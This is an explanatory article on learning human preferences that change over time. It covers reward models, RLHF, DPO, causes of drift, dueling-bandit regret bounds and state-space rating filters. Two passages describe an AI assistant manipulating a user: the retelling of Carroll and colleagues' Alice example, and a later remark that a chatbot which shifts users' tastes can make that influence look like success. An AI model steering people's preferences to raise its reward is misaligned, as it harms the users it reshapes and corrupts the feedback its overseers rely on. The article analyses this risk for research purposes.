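# Learning Human Values That Change Over Time: Non-Stationary Reward and Preference Models

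## Preference learning and the ways a preference record can change

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people value from their choices, usually between two options. Chatbot developers depend on it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The choices accumulate in a record, and the system learns from the whole record.

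A preference record can change because people change, because companies hire different raters to judge answers, or because the raters' instructions change. Most methods nonetheless treat the record as repeated measurements of one fixed set of preferences. Statisticians call a process non-stationary when the rules that generate its data change over time. Researchers in non-stationary preference learning study how a system should learn under those conditions, and in particular which recorded changes it should follow and which are due to noise, a change of raters or influence.

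### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard methods rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a score *r*, and the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

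If A has a score of 1.4 and B a score of 1.0, the difference is 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of about 60% that a rater prefers A. Scores of 101.4 and 101.0 give the same 60%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A record of comparisons therefore does not show whether raters found both answers excellent or both useless.

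A reward model extends the formula to text that nobody has judged yet. It is a model trained on human judgments that gives each possible output a score for how much people would prefer it. Engineers usually build one from an existing language model, adding a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

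$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons. Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer that the rater chose and *y_l* the answer that the rater rejected. This quantity, the loss, is close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and larger still when the rejected answer leads.

The main use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking.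 Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving far from the first step's model. The team could repeat the last two steps with new comparisons of the latest model's answers. The roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a preference record can contain considerable disagreement even before anyone's preferences change.

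Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible language model under RLHF's objective has a known mathematical form. They solved that form for the reward, which comes out as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt the extra term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

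$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the starting model's probability of the same answer, and β sets how strongly the method penalizes departures from the starting model. Training raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, and it adjusts most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

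### Where the assumption of fixed preferences enters

Neither loss depends on when a comparison was made. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset in which every comparison comes from one hidden reward function, which depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the month or the rater. Shuffling only the dates in the file would not change the trained model.

The assumption also enters at deployment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that existing methods optimise an AI system for a single static reward function even when users change while using it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) identifies another assumption, central to RLHF, that people can judge an answer reliably on the spot. Someone who rates career advice today may rate it quite differently after following it.

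Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B one year, and only 20 of 100 do the next. Separate fits put A's score 1.39 above B's in the first year and 1.39 below it in the second. A single fit to all 200 comparisons gives a difference of zero, as it would if the raters had chosen at random in both years. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that under a stationary method, changes in preference over time appear as label noise, the machine-learning term for recorded answers that are wrong by accident. The single fit has a higher average loss, 0.69 against 0.50 for the two separate fits, but a developer who noticed this would have no particular reason to suspect a change over time, because the data would look like ordinary disagreement among raters.

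Outdated judgments also continue to influence the model. Under either loss, the more badly the model misorders a comparison, the more that comparison changes the model. Once the model has begun to learn the new preference, each old comparison that contradicts it therefore has more influence than each recent one that agrees with it. Son and colleagues respond by letting the scores vary with time, which gives the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, and by using a forgetting factor to give old comparisons less weight. Whether an old comparison should get less weight depends on why the judgments changed.

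### Five causes of a changed record

Suppose raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one 100 times a month. In the first month, they prefer the blunt answer in 60% of comparisons. Over twelve months, that share falls to 42%. This is preference drift, meaning a change over time in which options the recorded judgments favour, whatever its cause. The monthly totals alone are not enough to identify the cause. It could be a change in the raters' values, beliefs or circumstances, a change of raters, instructions or interface, or influence by the system itself.

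Value change is a change in what a person cares about. For example, raters may have come to care more about kindness and less about candour. This is probably what most people mean when they say AI should keep up with human values, and it is hard to observe directly. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated moral questions. The paper distinguishes changes caused by reflection from those caused by tiredness or inattention. Tiredness and inattention add random variation to answers at any date, but they produce a trend only if something about the work also changes, such as session length.

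A person's choices can also change because they learn something new, even if their values stay the same. A rater who wants beginners to improve may switch to the gentle answer after reading that harsh criticism makes beginners give up. A change in circumstances can have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Nobody could tell from the orders alone whether Alice has recovered or has stopped caring about her health. Their formal model does not separate these explanations either, since it combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in one "cognitive state". *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise groups experience, new contexts and changed goals as reasons why one person's judgments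 shift. The distinction still matters in practice because beliefs can be false, and correcting a false belief may undo the change it caused.

The share of choices favoring bluntness can also fall without any individual changing, if raters who like bluntness leave and others replace them. The size of this effect depends on how much the newcomers differ from those they replace. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and tested reward models on a group held out of training. The models predicted 69.6% of that group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Turnover within that workforce would therefore have mattered little, but the contractors all came from the same vendors and had passed the same screening test, so the result does not extend to a move from contractors to the general public.

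Instructions and even seemingly trivial features of the screen also affect raters' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions to InstructGPT's contractors "evolved over the course of the project". Contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater who followed both sets of instructions would have reversed some choices without any change of values. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of screen layout by randomly assigning 917 people to five versions of the same task, marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Annotators marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 59.0% when they went through all their tweets for offensive language before going through them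 for hate speech.

Because the annotators were randomly assigned, differences between them cannot explain the gap. It is therefore an annotation artifact, meaning a pattern in recorded judgments that comes from how they were collected rather than from what raters value. The annotators labeled single tweets, and the size of the effect may differ when raters compare two answers. Kern and colleagues add that if the labels from each layout are equally valid, the effect amounts to "researcher-induced concept drift".

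The remaining cause is the system itself. A chatbot that always answers gently may accustom its users to gentleness, and their later votes will then favour it. In a second version of Alice's story, Carroll and colleagues suppose that training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so the assistant does that, and Alice ends up content with a diet she had asked it to prevent. Such influence changes a person's values or beliefs, so it overlaps with those causes. It differs from them because the system produced the change, and a learner that follows the change is learning from its own effect on people.

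Textbooks tend to cover this only briefly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "annotator drift" as labels that change over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Both are good ways to detect a change, but the book's entry does not distinguish a rater who has misremembered the guidelines from one who has reconsidered the question.

### Changes in the prompts and answers

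All five causes change how the raters on the job judge a given pair of answers. The mix of pairs can also change. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) describe the usual distinction in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. Real drift is a change in P(y|X), the probability of a label given the input. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|X) stays the same. Their example is a weather model that was trained on autumn data and now receives winter data. In preference learning, the input is a prompt with two answers, and the label is the rater's choice. If the early prompts came mostly from programmers who wanted their errors pointed out and the later ones from people in mourning, the share of choices favoring blunt answers would fall even though every rater would still judge every pair as before.

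Such changes are routine in RLHF. According to Lambert, developers want comparisons of answers from the current family of models, because those are the most useful for training it. A typical contract delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer may retrain the model in the meantime, so the blunt answer that raters see at the end may be much better or worse written than the one they saw at the start.

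The two sorts of drift are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, argue that drifts with different causes can look identical in the data and still need different responses. In one of their examples, doctors give a treatment mostly to the sickest patients. If the severity of the disease changes over the years, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as ever. In a preference record, the rater's identity plays the same role as severity. If the record doesn't include who made each judgment, turnover among raters alters P(y|X) and so counts as real drift, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Barboza and colleagues note that observational data alone cannot identify the cause of a drift while the variable responsible is unobserved.

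Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the content of the prompts lowered that figure only slightly, to 1.63. Within periods when the interface stayed the same, the share rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the periods were divided. It also rose among votes by the same person, by 1.90 points a month, so turnover among voters cannot fully explain the increase.

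Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the judges, who either raised their standards or looked more closely, but the vote data do not show which. The evidence is strong but has some weaknesses. The log identifies voters by network address and contains no prompt text, so the controls for content rely on tags and other recorded features. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat. A Bradley-Terry fit, which uses only the differences between scores, would therefore have shown almost none of a large change in how people judged AI.

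### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift is an abrupt change, as when the COVID-19 pandemic altered what consumers bought. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes steadily more common. Recurring drift is the return of an earlier pattern, and Khan and Sadaoui give the example of holiday spending. They use "incremental drift" for slow movement through intermediate stages. Monthly totals may not distinguish incremental from gradual drift, since the percentages can be the same whether a few raters switch sides outright each month or all raters lean slightly further each month.

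Whether a drift is sudden, gradual or recurring is weak evidence of its cause. New instructions usually take effect on a known day, but a shocking news story can change people's minds just as fast. Turnover among labellers is usually gradual, but a company can replace its whole labelling vendor over a weekend. The pattern of drift matters more for deciding which data a learner should keep. After a sudden and permanent change, old comparisons are misleading, but if the drift is recurring, a learner that has discarded them will have to collect them again.

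## Mathematical limits on following a changing preference

Old judgments make an estimate less noisy, but they record what people preferred at the time. Keeping fewer of them helps a learner follow changes in preference but makes its estimate more sensitive to random variation in the judgments. Mathematical results show how well any method can balance these two sources of error and how the best balance depends on how fast preferences drift.

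### Windows, forgetting factors and restarts

A sliding window uses only the judgments from the last *w* time steps and weights them equally. With a forgetting factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, the learner multiplies a judgment's weight by γ for each time step that passes. With γ = 0.9 and monthly steps, a judgment from this month has weight 1, one from last month 0.9, and one from a year ago 0.28. If every month brings the same number of judgments, the weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) months' worth of data. This sum, the usual measure of effective memory, is 10 months for γ = 0.9 and 20 months for γ = 0.95.

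A learner that restarts will, at certain times, discard everything it has learned and begin again. Restarts are easy to analyse, because between them the learner can use any method designed for fixed preferences, but they are wasteful. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) modifies an algorithm that erases all its estimates on a fixed schedule. Its partial restart keeps the old estimates and raises each one only by the most that its true value could have changed. Its adaptive restart happens only when relearning is expected to earn more reward than carrying on. Changes like these reduced dynamic regret, a measure of lost reward defined below, by 74% in one simulated environment and by 91% in another. Both were artificial tasks with numerical rewards, so the percentages may not carry over to human raters.

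### The best window in the running example

In the example of the blunt and gentle answers, there are 100 comparisons a month, and the share preferring the blunt answer falls by 1.5 percentage points a month, from 60% to 42%. Suppose a developer estimates the current share by averaging the last *w* monthly totals, including the current one.

Chance affects each monthly total. The variance of a share *p* measured with 100 comparisons is *p*(1−*p*)/100, which is about 0.0025 for any share between 40% and 60%. Averaging *w* months divides that by *w*. The average is also out of date. Its months are 0, 1, …, *w*−1 months old, so their mean age is (*w*−1)/2 months, and the estimate is too high by 0.015 for each month of mean age. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

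$$E(w)=\frac{0.0025}{w}+\left(\frac{0.015\,(w-1)}{2}\right)^2$$

| Window (months) | Noise (squared points) | Lag (squared points) | Total | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 14.1 | 18.2 | 4.3 |
| 13 | 1.9 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 9.1 |

A three-month window works best, though two or four months would do nearly as well. Using the whole record does much worse. At the end of the period, the thirteen monthly totals average about 51% for the blunt answer, so the developer would still rank it first even though 58% of choices now favour the gentle one.

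A general rule follows if *w*−1 is replaced by *w*, which matters little for long windows. Write *v* for the variance of one month's total and δ for the monthly drift. Setting the derivative of *v*/*w* + (δ*w*/2)² to zero gives

$$w^* \approx \left(\frac{2v}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The best window is therefore proportional to δ to the power −2/3, so if drift is ten times slower, the window should be 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times longer. In the example, the rule gives 2.8 months for the original drift and 13.0 months for the slower one. (The exact formula gives 3 and 13 whole months.) With the slower drift and longer window, the typical error falls only from 3.3 points to 1.7. A developer who collects eight times as many comparisons each month should halve the window, because recent data are then enough to control the noise.

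The same calculation works for a forgetting factor. With a long record, the variance is *v*(1−γ)/(1+γ) and the mean age of the data is γ/(1−γ), the same as for a window of (1+γ)/(1−γ) months. A forgetting factor of 0.5 therefore has the same expected error as the three-month window when the drift is steady. One month after a sudden change, however, the discounted average places half of its weight on the new preference, while the window places a third. After three months, the window contains only new data, but an eighth of the discounted weight is still on the old preference.

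### Variation budget and dynamic regret

Real preferences do not move at a constant speed, so theorists usually limit the total movement instead. A variation budget *B* is an upper limit on the distance that the true preference parameters θ may travel over *T* time steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert_2\le B$$

In the running example, the Bradley-Terry score difference between the two answers falls from 0.41 to −0.32. This change uses 0.73 of the budget whether it happens gradually or overnight. If the difference then returned to 0.41, the total used would be 1.46, even though the preference would have ended where it started.

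Dynamic regret is the reward a learner loses compared with one that makes the best choice at every time step. Static regret, the older measure, compares the learner with the best single choice for the whole period. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) give an example in *ANACONDA* where the two differ widely. Suppose that raters always prefer option 1 to option 2 in the first half of *T* rounds, and option 2 to option 1 in the second half. A learner that always chooses option 1 has a static regret of about zero, because neither option does better over the whole period. Its dynamic regret is *T*/4, because it loses half a point in each of the last *T*/2 rounds.

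### Dueling bandits

A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the result of that choice. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and sees which one a rater prefers, much as a chatbot developer does by showing a user two answers. With *P_t*(*i*, *j*) for the probability that *i* beats *j* in round *t*, *a_t* and *b_t* for the two picks, and *a_t\** for the best option at that moment, dynamic regret is

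$$DR(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big(P_t(a_t^*,a_t)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(P_t(a_t^*,b_t)-\tfrac12\big)}{2}$$

When the share preferring bluntness is 42%, each comparison of the blunt and gentle answers adds 0.04 to the regret. Comparing the gentle answer with itself would add no regret, but it wouldn't teach the developer anything.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, designed an algorithm whose dynamic regret is at most

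$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{SKT}\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde O\big(V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}\big)$$

depending on how one measures the drift. *K* is the number of options and *T* the number of rounds. *S* counts the switches, meaning the times that any preference probability changes. *V* measures continuous variation by adding up, over all rounds, the largest change in any pair's probability. The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the share in the running example moves once a month, *S* is 12 and *V* is 0.18.

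Both formulas come from adding up regret over separate stretches of time. With fixed preferences, finding a good option among *K* over *n* rounds incurs regret of about √(*Kn*). If the preferences switch *S* times at even intervals, regret is about √(*KT*/*S*) in each of roughly *S* stretches, or √(*SKT*) in total. If the preferences vary continuously, time can be divided into blocks of length Δ. Learning afresh in each block produces a total regret of *T*√(*K*/Δ), and drift within the blocks adds about Δ*V*. The sum is smallest when Δ is proportional to (*V*/*T*)^(−2/3), the same power law as for the window, and substituting that length gives the second formula.

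The algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method against each other. Each copy gives more weight to options that win. After every round it also adds a small fraction of the total weight to every option, so an option with a long losing record can recover quickly once preferences change.

Saha and Gupta also prove lower bounds. In their proof, a randomly chosen option beats all the others by a small margin, and a new random choice replaces it at each switch. Every algorithm must search again after each switch, so its regret on the worst such sequence is at least of the same order as the upper bounds. With 10 options, 10 switches and a million rounds, √(*SKT*) is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. With *V* = 10 in place of the switches, the second formula gives about 46,000.

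Those averages shrink as *T* grows only if the drift slows down. If preferences keep moving at a constant rate *u* per round, *V* equals *uT*, and the second formula becomes (*uK*)^(1/3)*T*. In the worst case, the loss per round then never falls below a certain level, however long the system runs. Making the drift ten times slower roughly halves that level.

### Adapting without knowing the amount of change

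Saha and Gupta's algorithm reaches these rates only if it is given *S* or *V* in advance. If it is not given *S*, the guarantee weakens to *S*√(*KT*), about 32,000 in the example with 10 switches. Kleine Buening and Saha removed this requirement with their algorithm ANACONDA, which assumes that at every moment one option, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time.

ANACONDA begins an episode by treating every option as good and comparing random pairs. It eliminates an option once another has built up a large enough estimated advantage over it during some stretch of rounds. An eliminated option might later become the best, so the algorithm also schedules replays at random, in which all the options temporarily return. Long replays are rarer than short ones, and all replays become rarer as the episode goes on. Ten thousand rounds into an episode, a 64-round replay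 begins with a probability of 1 in 800 in each round. When no good options are left, the algorithm starts a new episode. ANACONDA almost never eliminates the winner while it stays the same, so an empty set of good options is strong evidence that the winner has changed.

The resulting regret bound is Õ(*K*√(*S*^CW *T*)), where *S*^CW counts only changes of winner. If two poor options swap places every round, *S* is about *T*, but *S*^CW is zero. In the running example, the winner changes once, when the share for bluntness falls below 50%. This bound has a factor of *K* where Saha and Gupta's has √*K*, so it is weaker when there are many options and most switches change the winner.

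In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) asked whether a learner could also disregard changes of winner that are too brief or too small to add much regret. They call the remaining changes significant shifts. The answer depends on how orderly the preferences are. In their counterexample, a fair coin flip determines in each round whether option 1 is sure to beat option 3 or sure to lose to it, while option 2 nearly ties with both. Option 2 is a safe choice, but every comparison comes out 50:50, so the learner cannot identify it. In the worst case, any algorithm has a regret of at least *T*/8 even though no significant shift occurs.

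Kleine Buening and Saha also designed an algorithm that succeeds when the options can always be ranked and the margins between them satisfy two consistency conditions. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins and by no more than their sum. They note that models that give each option a score, such as the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, satisfy both conditions. This positive result is therefore relevant to reward models, provided the raters' choices fit such a model.

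### The guarantee for non-stationary DPO

A bandit learner chooses what to compare next, while RLHF developers often train on a finished record. Son and colleagues analyse that case for non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which adds a forgetting factor to the DPO loss. Their regret is the difference in expected reward, by the preferences of the present time step *T*, between the best possible model and the trained one. They prove that it is at most

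$$\tilde O\big(d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of comparisons and *B* is the variation budget. The theorem covers models that score an answer with a weighted sum of *d* fixed features. It assumes that the developer knows *B*, that every time step has enough comparisons, and that the starting model produces sufficiently varied answers.

The proof splits the error in the estimated parameters into a learning term and a tracking term. Learning error arises because the comparisons are limited in number and noisy, and it grows as γ falls and fewer of them carry much weight. Tracking error arises because raters made the older comparisons under different preferences. It is proportional to *B* and grows as γ approaches 1. The two correspond to noise and lag in the window calculation. Son and colleagues set

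$$\gamma = 1-\left(\frac{B}{dT}\right)^{1/2}$$

A related result helps explain the square root. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) studies a learner that discounts old feedback while choosing its own actions. Apart from constants, the main terms of its regret bound are *dT*(1−γ)^(1/2), from learning, and *B*(1−γ)^(−3/2), from drift. The two are equal when 1−γ = (*B*/(*dT*))^(1/2), which is the same choice of γ.

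In Son and colleagues' synthetic test, *d* is 8 and *T* is 100. The eight parameters form four pairs, and each pair moves through a quarter of a circle during the middle third of the record, so *B* is about 3.14. The formula gives 1−γ = √(3.14/800) ≈ 0.063, so γ ≈ 0.94 and the effective memory is about 16 time steps. The preferences stay fixed for the last 34 steps, so about 89% of the weight goes to comparisons that reflect the final preferences. An error in *B* has a limited effect. If the developer assumed a value four times too large, the effective memory would halve to about 8 steps.

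Under this bound, with *B* fixed, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many under the *n*^(−1/2) rate of standard methods for fixed preferences. More data improves the guarantee only if *B* grows more slowly than √*n*. If preferences drift at a constant speed and comparisons arrive at a constant rate, *B* grows in proportion to *n*, so the bound gets worse as comparisons accumulate. NS-DPO itself might not get worse, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on its error.

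### Bandit results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that discounted learners can do better than this. Lee and Oh's bound grows as *B*^(1/4)*T*^(3/4), so the bound per round shrinks as *T*^(−1/4), the same rate as in the NS-DPO theorem. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, reached *B*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3), the best possible dependence on *B* and *T*, for problems where the available options differ from round to round, as answers do from prompt to prompt. For a million rounds and a budget of 10, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from about 56,000 to about 22,000. Their method restarts at regular intervals and treats the drift within each block as a small error in a model with fixed parameters. It learns from numerical rewards and needs to know the budget, so the result does not directly improve NS-DPO's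 guarantee. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) has the same trade-off between drift and noise, with one part of its regret bound proportional to the memory length *H* and the other shrinking roughly as 1/√*H*.

The amount of computation required has also fallen. Most earlier methods for this kind of feedback return to stored observations in every round. Lee and Oh's algorithm keeps only a current estimate and a discounted summary of how much it has learned about each feature, so the computation per round does not grow with time. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, it had lower regret than every method they compared it with.

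Adapting to an unknown amount of drift has proved harder in practice than in theory. The MASTER algorithm tests for change and restarts, and it achieves the optimal rate for several kinds of bandit problem without knowing the amount of drift. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) reports that the test for change is ineffective over periods of up to at least 1.24 billion steps, so MASTER does little better over them than restarting at random. That is about a thousand times the number of votes in the Chatbot Arena data that Chen and colleagues analysed. Methods built around a dedicated change detector did better in the same experiments.

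A learner that forgets must also keep trying options it has rejected. With γ = 0.9, fifty trials of an option two years ago count as only four today. The proof in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires the discounted number of trials of an option to stay above a threshold. For a chatbot, this would mean regularly showing some users a style of answer that most users disliked when the developer last asked.

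Other results cover more complicated choices. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice of a continuous setting, such as the relative weight of two reward models. Its method compares two values on either side of the current one and uses the single vote to decide which way to move. The dynamic regret is O(*T*^(3/4)√(1+*P*/*D*)), where *P* is the total distance that the comparison sequence of settings moves and *D* is the width of the allowed range. The method does not need to know *P*. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) lets each comparison affect which situation comes next, as an answer affects the rest of a conversation. For episodes of *H* steps, this multiplies the main term of the unavoidable regret by *H*^(1/3), which is a doubling when *H* is eight.

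The amount of noise matters as well as the drift. A 2025 thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making*, gives the first lower bound for non-stationary linear bandits that depends on the variance of the rewards. Its algorithms improve on earlier ones when the total variance is small, but their regret still doesn't match the lower bound.

### Following every change

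All these guarantees of low dynamic regret define success as following the current preference, regardless of what caused it. The window calculation does the same, since it measures error as the distance from this month's true share. If the share favoring bluntness fell because a company reworded its instructions to raters, three months would still be the best window, and the estimate would track the effect of the new wording as closely as it would track a change in values.

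Some of the theorems let a learner ignore certain changes. ANACONDA's bound does not count changes among inferior options, and Suk and Agarwal's significant shifts leave out brief reversals. But a shift is significant in their sense if ignoring it would waste many of the learner's comparisons, so replacing all the raters in a weekend could easily qualify even though a slight but sincere change of mind might not.

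Static regret does not solve this problem, because the best single option over the whole period depends on all the recorded preferences, including any that came from tired raters or a confusing screen. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) also points out that methods designed only for dynamic regret may perform worse on static regret. Before applying the mathematics, someone has to choose between the two benchmarks, which means deciding how much past preferences should count.

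A further difficulty arises when the system itself influences users' preferences. Lee and Oh assume that the path of the true parameters is independent of the noise in the rewards, and Hu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues assume that the changes are settled before learning begins. A chatbot that changes its users' tastes breaks these assumptions. Applying dynamic regret to such a chatbot could even make its influence look like success, because its regret is zero once users have come to prefer what it already does.

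## Time-varying models fitted to historical comparisons and ratings

A sliding window or a forgetting factor estimates current preferences without describing how they change. A state-space model also describes the change, treating each option's score as a hidden quantity that moves by a random step in every period and each comparison as noisy evidence of the scores at that time. Fitting the model gives an estimate of each score for every date in the record, with a margin of error, and an analyst can compare changes in these estimates with the dates when raters or instructions changed. Much of the evidence about time-varying models comes from chess, Go, professional sport and film ratings, where records run for years and researchers can check forecasts against later results.

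### Predicting, updating and smoothing

In the running example, the hidden quantity *r_t* is the score difference between the blunt and the gentle answer in month *t*. It equals the log-odds of preferring the blunt one, so a share of 60% corresponds to 0.405. The model has two equations:

$$r_t=r_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\quad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,q)\qquad\qquad y_t=r_t+\eta_t,\quad \eta_t\sim N(0,v)$$

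Here *y_t* is the log-odds computed from the month's votes, *v* is the variance due to chance in those votes, and *q* is the drift variance, which sets how far the score typically moves in a month.

Suppose that last month's estimate was 0.405 with a variance of 0.04. The model first predicts this month's score. The random step is as likely to go up as down, so the expected score is still 0.405, but the variance rises by the drift variance of 0.0025 to 0.0425. Then 50 of 100 raters prefer the blunt answer. The observed log-odds are 0, with a variance of 1/(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04. The model then updates its estimate by averaging the prediction and the observation, weighted by their precision. The weight on the new observation, known as the gain, is 0.0425/(0.0425 + 0.04), or about 0.515. The estimate moves to (1 − 0.515) × 0.405 ≈ 0.196, a share of about 55%, and its variance falls to 0.021.

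Statisticians call this cycle *filtering*, which Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) define in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* as inferring the current state from the observations so far. Smoothing also uses later observations to revise earlier estimates. If raters split 50:50 again the following month, the filter's new estimate is 0.124. A backward pass then lowers the previous month's estimate from 0.196 to 0.132, or from 55% to 53%, because the second even split makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

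A deployed learner has to act on the filtered estimate because it has no future data. Smoothing is more useful for investigating what happened.

### The drift variance

The drift variance controls how quickly the estimate follows the votes. With 100 comparisons every month, the gain eventually settles at a constant, and the filter then weights past months exactly as a forgetting factor of one minus the gain would.

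| Drift variance per month | Typical monthly movement (points) | Long-run gain | Share of a sudden change absorbed in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 21% |
| 0.0025 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 53% |
| 0.025 | 4.0 | 0.54 | 90% |

A filter that adapts quickly also follows more noise. If one month's share is 5 points too high by chance, the estimate rises by 2.7 points with the largest drift variance in the table and by 0.4 points with the smallest.

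The state-space filter and the forgetting factor behave differently when feedback stops, which matters for raters who work irregularly. With the middle drift variance, a year without votes makes the filter's variance about 4 times as large. Under the equivalent forgetting factor of 0.78, the old votes lose 95% of their weight over that year, so the variance becomes about 20 times as large.

Analysts usually estimate the drift variance from the record. They run the filter over the whole record with each candidate value and calculate the probability of each month's result given the months before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and they choose the value that maximizes it. This takes a long record because one month's result may barely favor one value over another. In the worked update, the even split was less than 2% more probable with a drift variance of 0.0025 than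 with no drift. Duffield and colleagues warn that poor values for such parameters can seriously distort the filter's estimates.

Models with a fixed drift variance also make no allowance for sudden changes. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* points out this limitation and explores an extension that allows for them. Smoothing makes the problem worse. If a preference jumps overnight in the middle of a long record, a smoother with the middle drift variance places 44% of the jump in the month before it happened. An analyst could easily mistake the effect of new instructions for a gradual change that began before anyone issued them.

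### Chess and Go ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo developed the best-known rating system for chess in 1959. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Elo's system keeps only one number per player, so the size of the change does not depend on how much is already known about that player.

*Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) uses a state-space model for chess results and gives a quick approximate way to fit it to tens of thousands of players. The resulting system, Glicko, adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating. Players with uncertain ratings typically see their ratings change a lot after they play (Glickman, *Glicko-Boost*).

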